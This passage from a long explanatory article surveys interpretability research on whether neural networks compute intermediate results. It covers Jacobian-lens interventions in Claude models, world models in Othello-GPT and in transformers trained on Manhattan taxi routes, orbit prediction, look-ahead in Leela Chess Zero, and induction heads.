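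word scores = W · norm(J_ℓ **h**),

where norm rescales the vector and W is the grid of weights that gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

The averaging separates what a pattern represents from its effect in one prompt. In a question about legs, activity that represents a spider leads to the answer "8". In a thousand unrelated texts, the same activity would rarely lead to "8", but it would still make the word "spider" more likely.

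The method also gives each word its own direction at each layer, so researchers can swap one concept for another. Suppose the activity measures 4 along the "spider" direction and 0.5 along the "ant" direction, and the two directions are at right angles. The swap changes the activity to 0.5 along "spider" and 4 along "ant", and leaves everything else the same.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. "Spider" was among the highest-scoring words in its middle layers, and when the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6. The same method worked on a planned rhyme. The model had ended a couplet with "the coming fight", and replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The planned rhyme had therefore affected the word before it, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

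Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the remaining cases, the model may have used a shortcut, or the lens may have poorly estimated the direction representing the intermediate.

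### Was the answer hidden in the intermediate?

In Sonnet 4.5, exchanging intermediates such as "spider" and "ant" took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging answers such as "8" and "6", so the model used the intermediate before it had computed the answer. This is evidence against a simpler explanation. Spiders and the number 8 often occur together, so the "spider" direction might contain a little of "8", and the "ant" direction a little of "6". Exchanging the animals would then change the answer directly, without a second step, and both exchanges should take effect at the same depth.

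Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considered a subtler alternative in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might not need to identify France first. It could link champagne to a general notion of Frenchness, work out in parallel that the answer should be a capital city, and add the two together to get Paris.

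Nanda thinks the parallel explanation is unlikely. If it were true, exchanging the country and exchanging the capital should work about equally well, but exchanging the country worked significantly better in the layers that matter. He replicated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but on some prompts the two exchanges were about equally effective, so the parallel explanation is still possible for those prompts.

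Gurnee and colleagues also estimated each intermediate without the lens. They averaged the model's activity over prompts that implied the intermediate through different clues and asked different things about it. They then split each estimate into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the lens part fixed. Most of the activity related to an intermediate therefore had little influence on the answer, which is another reason to be cautious about probes.

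### Three steps of arithmetic

Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49 without written working. The lens ranked 21 first about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last few layers. The researchers checked this order without the lens. They computed the average difference in activity between prompts where the first sum was 21 and prompts where it was some other number, then added that difference at one layer at a time. Adding it changed the answer only around the depth where the lens had found 21. Adding the corresponding differences for 42 and 49 changed the answer at the later depths where the lens had found those numbers.

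Exchanges in Sonnet 4.5 showed what the model does with each result:

| Original | Replacement | New top answer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| 42 | 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| "doubled" | "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

Replacing a result with 63 leads to different answers depending on which result is replaced, because different operations remain. This is very hard to explain if the model is recalling stored answers, or if the replacement only pushes it towards a particular number.

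How the model does the first addition is less clear. Replacing 4 or 17 with another number had almost no effect, so the model apparently computes 21 in activity that the lens doesn't capture. It could add 4 and 17 with small tables like those Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition, then treat 21 as an input to a later calculation.

A model that can only predict the next token must avoid writing an intermediate result as its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found one way Claude 3.5 Haiku may do this when it completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Features for 4 + 5 made "9" more likely as an answer, but they also supplied the 9 for the multiplication. Other features, which responded to the type of expression, made the model more likely to use the 9 in the multiplication.

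### One edit, several questions

Two-hop results would be less impressive if a model needed a separate representation of France for each kind of question about it. To test this, Anthropic replaced the model's representation of France with its representation of China in four prompts, and the answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan (*A global workspace in language models*, 2026). If the model had used separate representations, the same edit should have changed at most one answer.

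The result was much less consistent outside geography. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 exchanges, covering sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. Of these, 76 worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchange. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country exchanges worked, but none of the 48 number-word exchanges did. Most failures occurred where the lens had barely detected the original concept. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. The evidence for a shared representation is therefore good for countries but weak for numbers.

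### What models can do without it

To find out which abilities depend on these representations, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions in Sonnet 4.5 at every token position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to write next, so that the removal would disrupt its internal processing rather than its ability to name an answer.

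The model still wrote fluently. Even with the most severe suppression, it did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, classifying sentiment, picking the odd one out, judging whether sentences were grammatical and finding answers in a passage. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Scores for summaries, translation, analogies, trivia, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets fell well below those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5.

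These results don't divide neatly into recall and reasoning, since trivia questions mostly ask for single facts. One difference is that multiple-choice questions supply the possible answers, so the model doesn't have to produce one as it does for trivia. Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survived as more automatic, but they cannot yet predict whether an arbitrary new task will survive, so for now "automatic" partly restates the result.

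A model can use the same information through an intermediate step in one task and without that step in another. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model while it read the question. It then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This doesn't mean it continued the passage by lookup, because a table of stored text couldn't write new Spanish sentences.

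On school mathematics problems, suppression reduced the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written text holds intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its internal activity.

### What the tools can miss

The Dallas and rhyming experiments used circuit tracing, which follows the steps in a copy of the model in which a trained stand-in replaces the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues call this copy a "replacement model". Even with 30 million features, the stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so each diagram includes error terms that nobody can interpret.

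The method also takes the original model's attention weights as given, so it can't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another. In a prompt that asked for the opposite of "small" in French, one crucial step seemed to work by changing where heads attended, and the tracing missed it. Such gaps are partly why Lindsey and colleagues could explain only about one prompt in four.

Interventions in the real model partly make up for this, though some of these checks are weaker than they look. The researchers fixed the model's activity up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer were guaranteed to behave as the diagram predicts. They therefore treat changes in the final output, such as "Austin" becoming "Sacramento", as the most important evidence.

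The Jacobian lens has different limits. It can name only concepts that are single tokens, so it reads "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension for longer words, using the model's average activity just before it would write each one. They used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven inside the model during a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the nationality the model gave changed from Russian to German. The lens also returns only a list of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear without any sign of how they are connected. It finds almost nothing readable in the first third of the network, and the researchers don't know whether there is nothing readable there or the lens fails to detect it.

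The length of the list can also overstate how many separate ideas the model is holding. The lens typically finds about 25 active words at once, but Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) note in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that many of these may be facets of a single idea. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer.

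Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and to report others that aren't there. He also points out that it finds the results a model stores but reveals little about how the model computes them. For the Dallas question, finding "Texas" with the lens doesn't show whether the model got from Dallas to Texas by lookup or by some other process.

The writer Erik Hoel is much more critical. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), he attacks the use of the lens, on which the rest of the study depends, to track consciousness. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarises some of his technical objections. He argues that much of the same structure already appears with the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's final word-scoring step directly to earlier layers. He also objects that the study's boundaries between groups of layers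 were drawn after the results were seen, and he found no clear boundaries in open models.

The first two points, which the study itself acknowledges, count against treating these layers as a distinct system. But the conclusion drawn from the spider experiment requires only an intermediate result that changes the answer. In all three Claude models, exchanges along the Jacobian lens's directions changed the answer substantially more often than exchanges along the older method's directions.

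### When two known facts don't combine

Behavioural tests, which don't use these tools, show that models often fail to combine facts they know. In 2023, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for cases where a model answers two single questions correctly but fails on the question that joins them. According to a survey of earlier work in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model may retrieve the right intermediate result and then fail to use it in its higher layers.

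The gap also appears when the two facts come in different languages. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports failure rates of up to 18% on two-hop questions whose parts the models had answered correctly. One remedy it tests is to ask the model for the intermediate answer first, then insert that answer into the second question. The model then has two ordinary questions to answer and no longer has to keep the intermediate answer in its internal activity.

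Models can fail even when both facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 language models with up to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of text. The test gave three people's birth years and stated that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them. The models had to give a birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The largest transformers were right about 50% of the time, but most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of background text, and no model reliably did better than guessing.

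These were base models, trained only to predict text, while the Claude models had further training and answered nearly all of their 50 two-hop questions correctly. Claude's success therefore doesn't show that every large transformer can combine two facts. Allen-Zhu suggests including examples of reasoning early in training, because the skill can be hard to add later.

In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used artificial text for a more controlled test of whether a model can join facts through an intermediate it has never used that way. In the Dallas example, the model would learn that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. It would practise two-hop questions about other states, but never one that goes through Texas. A standard transformer answered almost none of the questions that needed such an unpractised intermediate. A looped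 transformer also answered almost none, although it runs its layers more than once and so has another chance to look up the second fact.

Zhang and Chen then designed looped transformers that pass the intermediate result to the second loop as a token, much as if the model had written the word down and read it again. When they trained these models to predict only the answers, two of three versions got nearly all the questions right. This suggests that the ordinary models failed because the intermediate result wasn't in a form that the second lookup could use.

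But language models learn to predict every token, not just answers to questions. When Zhang and Chen trained their models that way, accuracy on the new combinations rose and then declined. The models could still recall both facts, but the decline came from the second step.

The order of the steps is also uncertain. The arithmetic results in Claude are consistent with each step happening in a later layer than the one before. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether this holds for factual questions with two, three or four hops, and looks for other mechanisms that could explain both the correct answers and the failures.

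## Do networks build an internal model of what produced their data?

Some tasks need a larger intermediate result than the single words and numbers in the last section. For example, when a board game is recorded as a list of moves, a reader has to work out where every piece now stands to know which moves are legal next. A network trained on such lists might do the same, or it might rely on regularities in the lists without working out the board. Researchers say that a network that works out the board has a world model, though they disagree about what that requires.

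### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so the colour of the disc on a square may depend on a long sequence of earlier moves.

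Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 symbols, one for every square that is empty at the start. The network never received a board, the rules or any hint about which squares are neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

Every game of Othello opens with one of four moves. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network on 20 million games, leaving out all those that open with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. The exclusion matters because a lookup table could otherwise continue a new game by finding the stored game with the longest matching beginning and reusing its next move. When a game opens with C5, no stored game matches even the first move.

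The result rules out a table of games, but the network could still be using a table of local patterns. As Li and colleagues point out, different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so the training games may have passed through some of the same positions as the test games. A rule about three or four squares in a row would also have come up millions of times in training games with other openings.

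To test whether the network tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activity. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, whose activity also contains traces of the moves. This suggests that the trained network's activity represented the board, and that the probe was not just computing it from those traces.

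They then edited the internal board. For a white disc on E6, for example, they adjusted the activity from the middle of the network onwards until the probe classified the disc as black. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves among the predictions and legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, where no stored game could supply the right moves, the average was 0.06 against 2.59.

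Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network's representation of the board was simpler than these probes suggested. It records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for mine, yours and empty were up to 99.6% accurate, while those for black, white and empty never got above 75%. Black plays on the odd turns, so a black disc is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones. A disc's colour is therefore the XOR of who owns it and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot compute an XOR because it takes a single weighted sum.

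With the right encoding, editing the network's internal board took only addition. Adding the "mine" direction for a square changed an opponent's disc into the player's own and reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per position.

The internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about move 30, the network increasingly found all the legal moves before the layer where probes could read the whole board correctly. Late in a game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so cruder rules may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these positions, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits for finding legal moves.

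### A board computed from local rules

To follow a game of Othello in one forward pass, a transformer with eight layers has to work out most of the board in parallel. It can't replay the game move by move, because each update to the board needs the result of the one before and a game can have 60 moves.

A network can build such a model from many small rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 analysis by Lin and colleagues, which found a neuron that roughly follows this rule: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is a guess, because if B4 already belonged to the opponent, playing A4 captures nothing along that row, and C4 may still be the player's own. Other parts of the network then have to correct the mistake. Lin and colleagues concluded that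 Othello-GPT had learned a bag of heuristics, and Nikankin and colleagues concluded much the same for arithmetic.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. They fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict the activity of each neuron in the MLP layers. With at most four questions in a row, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced neurons that had good trees with the trees themselves, but its performance dropped sharply when they deleted those neurons.

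Singh and colleagues also tested individual rules. For every playable square, they chose one line of discs that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons whose decision trees matched it. The probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 29% of positions with that line, compared with 9% of positions where a different line made the move legal. The network therefore uses these rules, but in most positions it had some other way of finding the move. More than half the neurons in layer 5 were also not described well by any decision tree, and they mention circuits found by others that carry changes of ownership from one turn to the next without following rules of this kind.

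### Model, table or neither?

The questions in these trees are about the board, not the list of moves. For example, a neuron that responds when C3 is empty, D4 is the opponent's and E5 is the player's own needs those three facts as inputs. The trees worked about as well when Singh and colleagues took such facts from the network's internal board instead of the real one. The rules they found are therefore evidence that the network first works out the board and then uses it to find legal moves.

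"Heuristic" may be the wrong word for the second stage, because the rules of Othello themselves define legal moves by local patterns. A move is legal if, in at least one direction, a run of the opponent's discs leads from the empty square to one of the player's own. Counting every direction and every length of run, there are 960 such patterns for the 60 playable squares. Any correct program has to check them in some way, whether it loops over the board or tests them all at once. A network that tested them all at once would contain hundreds of neurons that each looked like a narrow rule, but together they would be an exact method, with 960 patterns covering all 3^64 (about 3 × 10^30) ways of filling the board.

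The word fits the first stage better, since a rule like the one for A4 is only usually right. Even so, the network as a whole is an algorithm by the definition used here, not a lookup table, because it computes an intermediate result, the state of 64 squares, that no training example contained and that many later steps use. The algorithm is untidy and makes occasional mistakes.

Whether Othello-GPT has a world model depends on the definition. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses a modest one, an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. Othello-GPT meets this definition, however it computes the board state. It would fail a stricter definition that required the network's rules to be as general as the game's. Othello has one rule for flipping discs, which applies across the whole board, whereas the network's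 rule for A4 covers only one area.

If the internal board is a shared intermediate result, a network that learns two games should be able to use it for both. Chawla and colleagues trained networks like Othello-GPT on equal mixtures of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, trapped discs disappear and a move is legal next to any of the player's own discs. A third keeps Othello's rules but scrambles the symbols for the squares.

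Probes trained on one game could be used to edit the network's internal board in the other almost as well as that game's own probes, even when the rules differed a lot. For the scrambled variant, the two sets of probe directions initially had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical. Applying a single rotation to one set raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. The network had learned the same structure for both games, but in different orientations.

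Many move sequences are legal both in ordinary Othello and in the variant with fewer flips, but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced the circuit that selects between the two games. An MLP layer in the middle of the network marked the squares where the two boards differ, and one attention head in the next layer passed this information on. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games, 48% normally went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing the circuit's activity in one direction raised this share to 68%, and pushing it in the other lowered it to 1%.

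A separate set of rules for each game would not explain why one game's probes can edit the other's board. The results do not show how the network computes the board, so it could still use a bag of heuristics to do that.

Yuan and Søgaard's replication, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), trained seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello games. With 2,000 training games, the models' top predictions were illegal between a third and three quarters of the time. With the full set of about 20 million, every model's error rate was below 0.1%. When asked for two moves in a row, the models made mistakes in about 3% to 6% of cases. Yuan and Søgaard also learned mappings from one model's activity to another's, in some cases without specifying which positions corresponded, and reported up to 99% accuracy. They consider this much stronger evidence than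 the probes. The mappings are good evidence that the board isn't an accident of one architecture or of probing, but the models could also have all learned similar bags of rules.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that predicting legal moves is a poor test of whether a network knows the state of the world. They imagine a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

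Two stricter tests compare the continuations a network allows after different histories. If two histories lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, some continuations may be possible after only one history, and the network should allow those after that history but not after the other.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave the start and destination, followed by a direction such as "N" or "SW" for each step. One transformer trained on the shortest routes between taxi pickup and drop-off points, one on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks.

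All three transformers did very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and probes could read the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The first also found a true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. The stricter tests gave different results. The last two columns report tests in which the researchers sometimes replaced the transformer's turn with the legal turn it had given the lowest probability, then checked whether it still produced a valid route to the destination.

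| Training routes | Same continuations after reaching the same place | Different places told apart | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with noise | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

A perfect map would score 1 in both of the first two columns. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the transformers' routes. Even for the random-walk transformer, the map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the transformer made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors could not explain the result. They concluded that the transformers were very far from recovering the map.

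The Othello networks' results on these tests depended on their training data. A network trained on random games passed, and it kept making legal moves after the researchers forced it to make unusual ones. Another, trained on championship games, failed, although the two had done about equally well on the older tests. Expert games and shortest routes cover only a narrow range of the possible games and routes, so a network can predict them with shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

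In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (September 2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk transformer. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the transformer's activity at least 90% of the time. They then replaced the activity for the taxi's current intersection, partway through a route, with the activity for an intersection next to the destination, where a different turn was needed. In 200 such scenes, the transformer took the correct turn for the new intersection 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections.

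The transformer also represented the streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection and then gave the transformer a turn, the activity for the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%. The transformer also had what they call a goal compass, a circular pattern that represents the direction of the destination. Without it, the transformer still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

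On this account, the impossible streets appeared because the transformer had a good map but sometimes misidentified the taxi's position on it. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of its activity, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for a wrong one can be stronger. The test routes made this likely because their destinations were typically 32 turns away, against 9 in training, and the signal became especially weak when the taxi had travelled a long way and was still far from its goal. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for recognising the same place rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

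Many of these slips do no harm. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, so when the transformer confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal. It can then recover its place from its record of recent positions.

The reply is convincing for the random walks, although the improved score of 0.69 is well short of 1, but not for the other two transformers. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of intersections in the transformer trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained on noisy routes, using the same measure that gave 99.6%. The older probes gave better figures because they measured accuracy over all positions on the routes rather than at each intersection separately. The transformer that was best at finding shortest routes therefore seems to lack a good map, as Vafa and colleagues thought.

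Beckmann and colleagues propose asking which world-modelling abilities a network has instead of whether it has a world model. Storing an accurate map, tracking its position and choosing a direction are separate abilities, and a network can learn some without the others. The two groups partly disagree because they test different things. Vafa and colleagues judge a network by which routes it accepts, so they count a network that loses track of its position as having the wrong map.

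Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles with clues about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 for consistency. This is weaker evidence about the model's internals than the taxi results, since nobody examined them directly, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

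### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned the force that explains them.

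They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly. Then they trained it a little further to give the force on each planet, which according to Newton is

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already used this force internally should need only a few examples. The transformer's predicted forces were poor. When the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions, they got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

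F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

in which distance plays no part. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics.

The absurd formulas show that the transformer had no usable representation of force. They don't show that it uses five laws of gravity, because a search that was fitting errors would also be expected to produce absurd formulas. Kepler described planetary orbits without a representation of force, so the result leaves open what the transformer used instead.

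In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the transformer's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the transformer started with no information about which positions were close together. Training only partly corrected this. The best linear readout of position from the learned symbols accounted for 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. The network therefore couldn't measure distances accurately enough to compute a force that depends on them.

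Liu and colleagues gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, with some random noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the transformer could use:

| Past positions available | Variation explained by a readout of force | Variation explained by a readout of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

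When the transformer was given a long history of positions, it apparently used Kepler's approach, fitting an ellipse and continuing it. It represented the force, as in Newton's approach, when it was given only two positions. The longer history gave more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy would not favour Newton's method in a transformer that could use either.

The Newtonian result is less of a discovery than it sounds. For short time steps,

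next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration.

A network that receives only the last two positions must therefore compute something close to the acceleration to predict the next position accurately. In these simulations the sun's mass never changed, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. The network did not have to learn how force depends on mass, which was part of the law in the original test. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not test whether changing the force encoded in the network would change its predictions to match.

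The ellipse-fitting transformer estimates the shape of a new planet's orbit from its positions and then continues the curve. It has been described as effectively memorising its training distribution, which seems too harsh, because this is a calculation and it works for orbits that no training example contained. But fitting an ellipse doesn't help to predict the path of a comet that passes the sun once and never returns, or the force on a falling apple.

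Vafa and colleagues argue more broadly that a network with a world model should learn new tasks about that world more easily. On Othello, they trained networks a little further to give arbitrary yes-or-no answers that depended only on the board. A transformer that had already learned to predict moves was no more consistent in its answers for identical boards than one that started from scratch (0.70 against 0.71), and it was worse at giving different answers for different boards (0.62 against 0.84). Networks often treated two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When networks were asked to draw the board, their mistakes often left the set of legal moves unchanged.

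This is compatible with the 99.6% probes, because a network can compute the board and use it to choose moves without drawing on it when it learns something new. Editing experiments test whether the network uses the representation in the task it was trained on, while further training tests whether it relies on the representation elsewhere. The second test is closer to what people hope for when they say a system understands a game.

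### Looking ahead in chess

A player also uses a model of the board to think about possible future positions. Chess programs usually do this with a search that runs outside the neural network and tries out moves and replies one by one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether the network inside Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, had learned to look ahead by itself.

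Leela's network is a transformer, but unlike Othello-GPT it receives the current board directly, with each square as a token. Each square therefore has its own activations, so researchers can examine and alter what the network computes about one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues found that the network represents the best moves for later turns before it chooses the current one. In some positions the choice depended heavily on these representations, and interfering with them made the choice worse.

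A table that paired positions with good moves would not need to represent the later moves. The result resembles the planned rhymes in Claude, but it does not show that the network searches, since a network can represent one good continuation without comparing it with others. In a familiar attack, it might recognise the pattern and fill in the usual sequence of moves, as a strong player does.

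## Can a network apply a procedure to data it first meets in the prompt?

The networks in the last few sections worked with things that had appeared throughout their training, such as the 113 numbers of a clock, the squares of an Othello board or the intersections of Manhattan. Language models can often do something harder, which is to work with things that get their meaning only from the prompt. After "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a model continues with "dog" without being told to translate. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up a pattern from examples in its context (the text it has received so far). This changes the model's internal activity but not its weights.

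In the French example, the model had already stored the words, and the examples in the prompt may only have indicated which familiar task to perform, so the result doesn't show that the model learned anything new. A test that rules this out has to use a pattern that the weights can't contain.

### Induction heads

Consider a prompt of random words that starts to repeat itself:

lamp seven river cloud green lamp seven river

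The next word should be "cloud". A fixed table of what usually follows "river" would not help, because the right answer might be "spoon" in another random prompt. A table of whole prompts would be far too big to store.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described how two attention heads in different layers solve this problem. At every position, a previous-token head copies the identity of the preceding token into the current vector, so the vector for "cloud" records that "river" came before it. When the prompt ends with "river", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, searches for positions that "river" came before. The key at "cloud" matches, so the induction head attends there and copies the token, which makes "cloud" the likely next word.

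The two heads do their lookup in the prompt, not in a store of training text. The weights contain only the procedure, which works for any tokens. By the definition used here, that procedure is a small algorithm, and the marks are its intermediate results.

An induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer, so a model needs at least two layers to form one. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their predictions hardly improved beyond the first 50 or so tokens of a text. When the researchers changed the design so that each key could include the previous token's key, one-layer models gained the ability too. In deeper models, induction heads appeared during a short period early in training, just as predictions late in a text became much better. Induction heads also caused some mistakes. On the first page of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "Dursleys"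 but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models without MLP layers, the models lost almost all their in-context learning. They did not run this test on their large models, where their evidence was only that induction heads and in-context learning developed at the same time. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a removal test on models of moderate size. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did only somewhat better. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

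Some induction heads match patterns as well as identical tokens. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found one that responded to lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the right pattern, often skipping lines that shared a word but had the wrong pattern. They compare this to a nearest-neighbour search within the prompt. The stored cases are the examples in the prompt, and training supplied only the measure of similarity, though a critic could still fairly call the process interpolation.

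In-context learning also relies on mechanisms other than copying. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function vector heads, which carry a representation of the task, such as naming a country's capital.

### Fitting a function to the examples

An induction head can only return something that is already in the prompt. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues gave transformers a task whose answer could not be copied from the prompt. For each prompt, they drew a new list of 20 random numbers, **w**, which the transformer did not see. The prompt contained inputs **x** with their outputs **w** · **x**, followed by a new input whose output the transformer had to predict.

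If the inputs are lists of two numbers, a prompt might show that (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives −2. Then **w** is (3, −2), and the input (2, 5) should give 2 × 3 + 5 × (−2) = −4. Copying the output of the nearest example in the prompt, (0, 1), would give −2.

The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Least squares, the standard method for fitting such functions, needs 20 examples to get the answer exactly right. Averaging the nearest examples did far worse than either.

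The transformer could not have done this by reusing a similar **w** from training. It had trained on 32 million values of **w**, but Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match would give an error of about 0.2. They also trained a transformer on only 10,000 values of **w**, and it did about as well as the original, although the best match would have given an error of about 0.5.

With few enough training tasks, however, transformers do recall them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on M different lists of eight numbers, with some random noise in the outputs, and compared them with two ideal methods. One recalls the training lists and averages them, giving each list a weight proportional to

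exp( −(sum of its squared errors on the prompt's examples) / 2σ² ),

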